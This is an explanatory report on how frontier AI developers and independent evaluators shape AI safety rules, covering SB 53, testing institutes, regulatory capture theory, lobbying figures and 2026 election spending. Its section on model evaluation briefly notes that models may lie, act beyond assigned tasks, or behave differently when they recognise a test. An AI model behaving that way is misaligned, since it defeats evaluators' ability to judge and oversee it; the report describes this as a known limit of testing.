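# Influence of AI developers and independent evaluators over AI safety rules

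## Developers, evaluators and the stages of writing a safety rule

AI safety rules set out what companies must do, or have promised to do, to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. For example, a rule may require a company to test a new system before release or to report accidents to a public authority. The companies that build the most capable systems regularly advise the governments that write these rules, and often help draft them. Organisations that test those systems without building their own also take part, mostly with smaller budgets and with whatever access the companies grant them.

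### Who builds and who tests

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "highest capability", and California based its definition on computing power. Its statute SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

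An independent evaluator tests models or reviews safety practices without being part of a developer or government. One such evaluator, the nonprofit METR, studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR publishes its findings but cannot order a developer to do anything. It takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models.

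Governments have set up their own testing institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that the state should do this work because developers' own safety research followed no common standard and because only governments hold the secret knowledge that some national security tests require. The American counterpart, which has changed its name more than once, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It tests models before release under agreements with developers, and had completed more than 40 evaluations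 by May 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Neither body is a regulator. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the developers was legally required to listen to the American centre, and that the British one also lacked direct regulatory powers.

The work all these testers do is called model evaluation. Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as hacking into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. A third kind examines the company and its safety procedures. The results can lead a developer to add safeguards, test again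 or postpone a release. They are weaker evidence than the results of a car crash test, because a model may behave differently outside the test or recognise that it is being tested.

### From company policy to statute

The rules that apply to frontier models differ in what happens to a developer that ignores them.

The weakest kind of safety rule is a frontier safety framework, a policy that a developer writes and publishes for itself. It names the dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and the safeguards it will then apply. METR says that it prototyped the idea behind these frameworks and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Unless a law backs the framework, the developer can rewrite it at will.

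In a voluntary agreement, a company makes a promise to another party, usually a government. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed one at the White House in September 2026. NPR reported that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", a phrase that The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’* repeated. A company that breaks its pledge risks its reputation but faces no fine under the pact.

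A technical standard describes how to do something in enough detail that two people would do it the same way. Several evaluation organisations have adopted one called AEF-1, which covers the working conditions an evaluator needs and the conflicts of interest it should disclose. Standards are not binding by themselves, but a law can give them legal effect. In the European Union, once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the relevant law.

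A code of practice sets out a way to meet duties that a statute already imposes, so a company that follows the code can show the regulator evidence of compliance. The EU has such a code for general-purpose AI models under its AI Act. Statutes are the highest stage. A legislature passes them, and they can carry penalties, as SB 53 does.

This ranking is rough, as SB 53 shows. The statute requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and forbids materially false statements about that compliance. California's legislators noted in the act's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The framework, which ranks lowest, thus gained the force of a statute, which ranks highest, while developers still write its contents. A company can therefore shape a law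 well before legislators draft it, by establishing a practice that the law later makes compulsory. If METR's account of the frameworks' origins is right, an evaluator can do so too.

### Five stages in the life of one rule

Suppose a legislature wants a rule that developers must test for dangerous cyber capability before release. That wording leaves nearly everything open. People settle what it means in five stages: choosing the problem, drafting, amending, filling in technical detail and checking compliance.

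**Choosing the problem.** Somebody first has to decide that hacking deserves a rule ahead of job losses, chatbot addiction or other possible effects of AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on risks it describes as neglected, cites the political scientist Deborah Stone's point that defining a problem is a political act because it steers attention. Elected leaders make the formal choice, but the candidates come from the people who brief them, including companies, researchers, campaigners and the press. Developers may have the most influence at this stage. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 of them, more often than any other channel.

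**Drafting.** Whoever writes the first text decides what "dangerous" and "release" mean, and therefore what the rule covers. The drafters are usually a legislator's staff, agency officials or an appointed group of experts, and outsiders may supply them with wording. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards "catastrophic risk" only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model that helps a human criminal, step by step, to break into a bank falls outside that clause. The statute also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that uses a new model only among its own staff has not deployed it. SB 53 deals with internal use separately, through confidential summaries to a state office. If the drafter of the invented cyber rule forgot about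 internal use, a company could run a model internally for months without testing it.

At the amending stage, legislators can change "must test" to "must publish a summary of any tests", exempt companies below a certain size or delay the starting date. A governor or president can also refuse to sign the bill. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have set up a regulatory framework against catastrophic harm. He then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower and as reliant on transparency.

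**Filling in technical detail.** Someone still has to choose the hacking tasks, the score that counts as dangerous, the number of attempts the model gets, and whether testers may switch off its safeguards. US federal agencies often settle such details through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to respond in writing or at a hearing, and must consider the responses before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Standards bodies and consortia also settle some of the details, often less publicly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses the American testing centre, runs a consortium through which companies, universities and others advise on how to measure AI systems. It had grown to about 280 members by May 2026, when FedScoop's *NIST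 AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had made no records of the consortium's meetings public.

Details such as the time allowed for testing matter at this stage. AEF-1 includes a guideline that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A developer that lost the vote on the cyber rule could still get much of what it wanted by persuading the test's writers to allow only five days, or to pick tasks that its models are sure to fail.

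**Checking compliance.** The last stage is checking whether the developer ran the test, and ran it honestly. The developer can vouch for itself, a regulator can inspect, or an independent evaluator can repeat the test. SB 53 relies on the developer's own account. Before or at release, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, if they did at all. No law required outside evaluation at the end of September 2026, according to NPR; the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous audit, which leaves the developer and the evaluator to decide between themselves what an outside check should include.

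### Capture and ordinary participation

Developers can take part at every stage, and some of their participation is useful because they know things about their models that nobody else does. Wei and colleagues call a degree of industry involvement both inevitable and desirable. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to companies with a stake in the answer.

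When influence over rules goes wrong, it is usually called "regulatory capture", but writers use the term in very different senses. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* cites, applies it to any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, every successful letter to a legislator is capture, including one from a charity. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a narrower definition, in which an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly turns that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The narrower definition is the one that matters for AI safety rules, because it allows for a company to take part in writing them, and even get its way, without capturing them.

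Anyone who alleges capture in this sense must first say what the public interest is, clearly enough for others to refute the account. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry benefits is not enough, because a company may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the company.

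Carpenter and Moss give an old example of how easily people assume, without evidence, that policy moved towards the industry. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railroads, because it would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is evidence only that one interested observer expected capture.

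Suppose the final cyber rule lets each developer choose its own hacking test. The case for capture would be strong if an earlier draft had prescribed a common test, developers had privately asked for its removal, officials had adopted their wording without giving a public reason, and the change had made dangerous models easier to release. The evidence would point to expertise if developers had shown publicly that the common test gave false results, evaluators with nothing to gain had confirmed this, and the replacement caught more dangerous models than the original. Much of what a researcher finds will fall between these two cases, with evidence that a company asked for a change and that the change was made, but no record of the reason.

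Defining the public interest is the hardest part. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly all the interviews. Carpenter, in an article on ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and looking for departures from their intent. This works fairly well for technical detail and compliance checks. But it cannot detect capture of the statute itself, and much of the argument about AI concerns statutes that legislators were still writing or had only just passed.

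Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests make a regulation less useful than it could have been but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. In the conclusion to the same book, they write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. Capture can make a rule too strict or too weak. A hacking test that only the largest companies could afford would keep out smaller rivals, which is the danger emphasised in the classic economic theory of capture. A test that no model could fail would not constrain any developer, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules, or none. Capture need not involve bribery, as *A Framework for the Private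 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, and it need not come from AI companies, since lawyers, media companies and health care providers also have livelihoods to protect from AI.

People disagree about whether any of this has already happened to AI policy. Most of the interviewees in early 2024 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a summary of a 2026 study, treats the industry's control as an established fact. These judgements were made two years apart and may rest on different meanings of "capture".

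### The claim about speed and influence

The claim under examination is that developers gained influence over safety rules by advancing AI capabilities quickly, and that evaluators, who built no models of their own, did not gain the same influence. Even if developers did have more influence, speed may not be the reason. In most industries, companies that a rule will bind get a hearing however quickly they innovate, and rich companies can pay for lobbyists whether or not their products lead the field. To attribute the difference to speed, one would want evidence that leading developers got more of what they asked for than slower companies of similar wealth, and that evaluators with good evidence but no models failed where those developers succeeded. A clear case of an evaluator's idea ending up in a binding rule would count against the claim, at least in its strong form.

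Proving influence also requires less than proving capture. Fast-moving developers might have shaped the rules more than anyone else and improved them. The claim about speed might also be false even if some company captured a rule with money from an older business.

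## Why governments turn to the companies with the most capable models

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in September. Until then, almost nobody outside the company can find out what the model does. Its staff know whether the model can break into a bank's network, how often it ignored instructions during testing, and which safeguards are still unfinished. An official who wants to write a rule about such models can either wait until September or ask the company for this information.

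Private knowledge of this kind could give a company with a technical lead influence over the rules, but only if officials need the knowledge badly enough to ask for it, the company is free to refuse, and its answer changes what the officials write. There is good evidence that officials need the knowledge, but much weaker evidence that companies' answers affect the rules.

### What officials cannot find out for themselves

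*Law Proofing the Future* attributes officials' reliance on industry experts partly to agencies' lack of authority and money. Its author, Gregory Dickinson, is sceptical of new technology laws and uses this point to argue that legislators should mostly leave AI to long-standing general law, such as liability for harm. Wei and colleagues describe the same imbalance, though they want stronger protection against industry influence. Their interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than was then customary in the industry, and that companies could answer official inquiries slowly or incompletely.

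Even a company in fifth place knows its own unreleased models better than any official does, but only the leader can report first-hand how models at the next level of capability behave. Legislators value that information because a rule takes a long time to pass and has to fit models that do not exist when they start work on it. The leader's advantage is temporary and shrinks when a rival catches up or outside testers get access. If several companies are close together, an official who doubts one company's answer can ask another.

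Officials may want to use the model as well as know about it. For example, a developer might have a new model that finds software flaws better than any other, and supply it only to customers it has approved. A defence ministry that relied on the model to protect its networks would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and the ministry's staff would learn most of what they know about the model from the company's engineers. If legislators asked the ministry for its view of a bill on cyber-capable models, it would answer partly as a customer, even if nobody at the company had threatened anything.

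A developer can also withhold cooperation. Its agreement with the American testing centre lasts only as long as both sides want it, and a developer that disliked the centre's conclusions could give it less time with the next model. This is a possibility rather than a documented practice, and none of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that AI companies were using private threats to influence policy. Laws such as SB 53 also limit what developers can refuse by making some disclosures compulsory.

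Success also gives a company standing with policymakers. In seven interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues they worried that policymakers defer to technical expertise or social position. Some executives who oppose regulation tell officials that the people who build models understand them and are not afraid of them, and dismiss outside experts as out of date. According to the interviewees, some politicians like to be seen with a "cool tech CEO". Speed in building models may matter more here than at any other step towards influence, because an evaluator can gain knowledge by testing a model but cannot gain a builder's reputation that way. However, fame does not always reflect a technical lead, since one interviewee pointed out that companies also promote well-known AI personalities who may not understand the systems.

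### Free labour for busy allies

Researchers have long found that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this pattern by treating lobbying as a form of help, rather than as persuasion or vote buying. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can supply policy analysis, information about how other legislators are likely to react, and labour, such as drafting an amendment. This help lets legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

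The theory borrows the household budget from economics. Let *E* be the hours of work that a legislator's office has available, *A* its progress on AI safety and *O* its progress on other issues. If a unit of progress on AI costs *a* hours and a unit on other issues costs *o* hours, then

*a* × *A* + *o* × *O* = *E*

The legislator chooses the combination she values most among those her resources allow. In this theory, lobbying changes which combinations are possible for her without changing her values.

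In an invented example, a legislator has 100 hours of office time and spends 30 on AI and 70 on everything else. A company saves her 10 hours by writing a speech she was going to give anyway. If she divides the saved time in the same proportions, only 3 of the 10 hours go to AI. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a simple grant. A colleague who gives AI 60 per cent of her time would put 6 of the saved hours into it, which is why lobbyists prefer their strongest allies.

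They argue that lobbying more often resembles a matching grant, in which the help is useful only if the office also does some of the work. If the company's experts do half the work on every AI amendment, a unit of progress takes the office 5 hours instead of 10. The same 30 hours produce six units instead of three, which gives the legislator a reason to pull staff away from other issues.

Such help is more valuable when it is hard to get elsewhere. Any competent policy group can summarise a bill, but before a developer releases its newest model, only the developer, or someone it has given access, can explain how a proposed test would have worked on that model. Hall and Deardorff also expected lobbyists to favour legislators who can get more done with the same help, such as the leaders of the committee in charge of a bill. Hall and Miler extended the theory to government agencies, arguing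 that lobbyists subsidise legislators who intervene in agency decisions. A company could therefore go through a sympathetic member of Congress to reach the officials who write a technical test.

Hall and Deardorff predicted that legislators would also give access to like-minded public interest groups with no votes or donations to offer, because such groups can supply research and legislative help. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Berry's argument that credible research gives citizen groups a considerable advantage in Washington. An evaluator with good test results should therefore be able to get access to legislators who share its aims. If it can't, the likely causes are a lack of staff to do the legislative work or a lack of access to the models, rather than the fact that it has never built a model.

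Hall and Deardorff's theory assumes that legislators can usually tell what a lobbyist wants, which looks doubtful for AI. They reason that interest groups take public positions and that a lobbyist caught lying loses legislators' trust. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A legislator who mistakes such a company for an ally may accept a definition that defeats the purpose of her bill, and she may have no one on her staff who would notice.

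Hall and Deardorff built their theory to fit patterns that earlier researchers had found, and offered its predictions for later testing. Their theory makes it plausible that private knowledge leads to access, but it is not evidence about AI companies.

### Dependence without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described an advantage that companies have even without lobbying. Governments depend on private companies to invest and create jobs, and voters punish governments for a bad economy, so officials avoid policies that might reduce investment, often before any company has complained. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books contrasted his view with the habit of treating corporations, unions and churches as interest groups that are, or could be, equal. Blokland's *Politics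 is no Match for Business* applied the idea to Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory.

Arguments about AI appeal to national security as well as jobs and investment. Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly tell American policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States can win a race with China. The AI Accountability Lab notes that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies.

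This dependence only partly supports the claim about speed. Lindblom was writing about business in general, and a company can offer a region a data centre or a car factory without leading in AI. A lead in capabilities adds to a company's bargaining power when the government needs a product that only the leader can supply. If two or three companies can supply it, the government still depends on the industry but not on any one company, and the leader has less bargaining power.

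This kind of dependence is also very hard to observe. If an official softens a rule to protect investment without being asked, there is no letter or meeting for a researcher to find. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent and action by the industry, so it would not cover this case, though the public could lose just as much as it would from capture.

Pluralists dispute that business has a standing advantage. An article in The Public Interest describes their view that the power of business varies with public opinion, the state of the economy, the political skill of particular companies and the strength of other groups. If they are right, developers' influence could fall sharply after a serious accident, even if their models kept improving. Lindblom's account suggests that much of that influence would survive as long as governments still wanted the investment.

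### When technical detail drives other people away

Companies can gain control of a rule by withholding information or by sending too much of it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examined how US agencies write rules, starting with the pollution and toxics rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Agencies must consider all the comments they receive, but the law hardly requires anyone to be brief or selective. Well-funded companies therefore have good reason to send long comments, follow-up memos, requests for meetings and, later, petitions to reconsider the rule.

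As the file grows, the issues multiply and become more technical. Groups with less money cannot pay people to read it all, and some stop taking part. The agency then loses the people who would have pointed out which material was irrelevant or wrong, and its overstretched staff are left with a huge record and mostly one side to explain it. In Wagner's account, a participant can win by exhausting its opponents rather than convincing them. She calls this information capture, and argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and, in some circumstances, when no company has planned it.

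AI safety rules seem to have the features that worried Wagner. They are technical, and a dispute about how many attempts a model gets on a hacking test is hard to explain to donors or journalists. A small evaluator would have to take people off testing to read a thousand-page record.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in comments to US federal agencies about AI. They collected 40 dockets (the public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 agencies. After removing comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to help extract the sources cited in these comments, then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

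Businesses' comments contained fewer references than those of any other kind of organisation, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming agencies with technical literature. At equal length, universities supplied 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

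Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is fair, but it does not address much of Wagner's argument. They held length constant, which removed sheer volume, one of Wagner's complaints, from the comparison. Their category of websites mixes news stories with company blogs and technical reports, so a developer's online account of its own tests might not have counted as research. Phone calls and private meetings do not appear in a docket unless somebody files a note of them. Since many of the dockets had not led to a regulation, the researchers could not measure whether the evidence changed what any agency did.

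Wagner's mechanism may also have had few chances to operate so far. Agencies issue many requests for information about AI but few binding rules, and a company has less reason to exhaust its opponents over a request than over a rule that could block a product launch. In early 2024, only one of the interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues described anything like information overload.

### What close observers report

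Much of what passes between companies and officials is private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who see some of it. Kevin Wei conducted the interviews online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and ten people or groups from think tanks, advocacy organisations and a foundation. Most were in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The table lists some of the main channels of influence and the number of interviews in which experts raised each one.

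| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers whose work may reach policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Release some facts and withhold others |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from deference to builders and famous executives |
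| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money or other benefits to politicians |
| Information overload | 1 | Send more material than officials can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of a standards body |
| Private threats | 0 | Threaten lawsuits, bad publicity or other harm |

Companies set the agenda by hosting workshops where policymakers learn which risks to worry about, publishing safety policies that then look like the natural model for a law, and choosing the measurements by which others judge a system safe. They also like to argue about engineering details. One interviewee compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, where the outsider always knows less. A technical lead helps a company in such an argument, and the focus on engineering details keeps out groups whose objections are not technical.

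The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how much it changed policy. Wei showed the interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, so the answers may partly reflect the list. None of the seventeen interviews was with someone from a leading developer, who might have disputed what the others said. The interviews are enough to identify likely channels but not to estimate their strength, and they took place before most of the American rules on frontier models existed.

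One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to infer a cause from such testimony. An interviewee recalled that the top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, his meetings on AI policy. The former aide may have arranged this, but Schumer's office might equally have wanted two people from one of the largest companies in the field.

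In the interviews, two experts independently brought up Mistral, a French startup that does not fit the claim about speed because it had no technical lead over the American developers. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had a stake in the company, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Lobbyists in Europe also appealed to the desire for strong local AI companies. Political connections and national pride got Mistral a hearing that it might not have gotten on the strength of its models alone.

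### What press reports record

For the 2026 study that the AI Accountability Lab summarised, Abeba Birhane and six colleagues used earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms of corporate capture in five categories. They tested the list on 25 news articles, then applied it to 75 more from the news agency Reuters. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. The researchers marked 249 instances of the mechanisms by hand, or about two and a half per article.

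The two most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, especially through arguments that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and what the researchers call elusion of law. The second category covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. This is a very broad view of influence over rules, because a company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking a law, but that does not mean it helped to write one.

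The figure of 249 counts signs of corporate capture, with no matching count of occasions when evaluators or campaigners got their way, so it can't be used to determine who won more often. Reporters also decide what enters the record. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which journalists quoted corporate figures far more than anyone else. An article may be full of company arguments because of whom the reporter called, whether or not legislators were listening. The researchers call their study primarily descriptive and say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

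Their term "Big AI" also makes the claim about speed harder to assess. It groups OpenAI and Anthropic with Apple, Amazon and other large technology companies, some of which had enormous political influence before they built any advanced model. This grouping makes sense for a study of corporate power, but it hides any difference between the influence a company gets from its wealth and the influence it gets from being ahead in AI.

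Both studies emphasize companies' attempts to shape debate, which makes it more likely that companies do try to shape it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because policy experts read the news and may have formed their views from it. It also does not show that these attempts changed any rule, which would require evidence from drafts of the rules.

### Where a lead stops helping

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to avoid opponents and seldom approach undecided legislators. If they are right, a company's knowledge helps legislators who already agree with it but does little to persuade others. For example, a senator who wants strict limits on cyber-capable models would have no use for a company's draft of a weak rule, however expertly written.

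Having the most capable model also gives a developer's opponents arguments to use against it. When a developer tells officials that its new model can hack into banks, it demonstrates its expertise but also strengthens the case for regulating such models. If it kept quiet about the danger, it would have less to offer the officials who came to it for information.

Leading companies do not all want the same rules. Wei and colleagues found that industry actors sometimes pursue opposing outcomes, in which case at least one technically advanced company must lose. A government that depends on a single supplier also has good reason to reduce that dependence by buying from the supplier's rivals, training its own testers or passing a law that compels disclosure.

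Finally, officials can listen to a company without doing what it asks. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they did so partly to build a record that would stand up in court.

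## How revenue from AI models becomes political influence

Even a developer with information that officials need must employ people to explain it to them, in dozens of offices over many months. Revenue from AI models can pay for this staff, for election campaigns (often through the fortunes of founders and investors), and for salaries that attract former officials. If developers gained their influence mainly through this spending, a lead in capabilities mattered because it was profitable, and a company with less capable models but the same income should have gained as much influence.

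### From models to money

A more capable model can do more of a customer's work, so its developer can charge more or find more customers. Investors who expect this to continue will pay a high price for a share of the company long before it makes a profit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calls OpenAI and Anthropic two of the highest-valued startups in history. Nvidia, which designs the chips developers use to train models, was worth about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and about $6 trillion in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

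A company can be rich without leading in AI. Meta made its fortune from advertising. It reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which it launched what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called its first frontier model (Meta, 2026).

A company can also have a very capable model without selling it widely. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, and Anthropic released it only to a limited group of cyber defenders. Governments can interrupt sales too. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns, and that rules for releasing new models then became one of the main subjects of AI lobbying. A technical lead can therefore give a company both a stronger reason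 to lobby and the money to do it.

### Lobbying in Washington

Federal law requires companies that lobby Congress and the executive branch to disclose their spending every quarter. Infobae took the figures below for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI from the companies' filings. Meta's latest figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google's figure is a year older and comes from *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025).

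| Company | Lobbying spending | Quarter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | $5.8 million a year earlier |
| Google | $3.6 million | July–September 2025 | Regularly above $3 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September 2026 | Never above $2 million before |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September 2026 | $1.6 million in January–March 2026 |
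| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September 2026 | $1 million in January–March 2026 |

The comparisons for Google and Nvidia come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, and those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

Meta spent almost four times as much on lobbying as OpenAI, and it was already the biggest spender in 2025, before it had what Zuckerberg calls a frontier model. This is partly because Meta has more issues to lobby on, including privacy, content moderation and digital taxes. But the older companies also led in lobbying on AI alone. Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The number of lobbyists follows a similar pattern. Fortune (2026) counted 307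 working for six companies in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, had 88 and Meta had 86, while Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the other 133.

These figures fit wealth better than speed as an explanation, although the sums are tiny for companies of this size. Meta spent less than 0.01% of that quarter's revenue on lobbying. A much smaller company could afford to spend as much, so revenue alone can't explain why some companies lobby so much more than others.

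The timing also weighs against the idea that lobbying money made the leading developers influential. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic hardly spent any time in Washington a few years ago. OpenAI first spent more than $1 million on lobbying in a quarter in 2026, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were already describing AI companies' influence on policy. Lobbying budgets probably didn't create the two developers' access, though the money may have helped them keep or extend it.

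*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 per cent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. POGO put their combined total at about $7.5 million, but the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia reported under a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying statute. That difference makes the companies harder to compare, but it does not explain why the stated total exceeds the sum of the three figures, so the lower total is safer to use.

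A lobbying filing lists the subjects a company raised, but not how much it spent on safety rules or whether it wanted a clause strengthened or removed. OpenAI's filing covered cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Anthropic's included export controls, children's online safety, electricity costs for data centres, and the executive order that renamed AI "superintelligence". According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), declared spending is not evidence that a proposal passed or that a company got favourable treatment.

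### The 2026 elections

Election money is easier to connect to a position on AI safety because the main groups announced what they wanted. They worked largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

The super PAC Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, favored light federal regulation and opposed separate state rules. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has a stake in OpenAI. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and support stricter safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's side. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports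 that Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one of which pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates friendly to AI.

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic also announced a gift of $20 million in company money to Public First Action, the network's advocacy organisation. Anthropic (2026) argued that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards, and that the policies it supported would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. In July it gave another $20 million, and Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence the election of any candidate. Its February announcement had not mentioned this restriction. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, had described the first gift as support for a group backing congressional candidates.

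Both descriptions are partly right. Public First Action supports two committees that give money to candidates, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. If Anthropic pays for the organisation's research and issue advertising, other donors' money can go to elections, even if none of Anthropic's does. The gifts also served some of Anthropic's commercial interests. For example, it wanted measures against "distillation attacks", in which a company uses a rival's model to train its own. This doesn't make the policies bad for the public, but it means Anthropic's support for regulation isn't evidence that it was acting against its own interests.

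#### The primary in Manhattan

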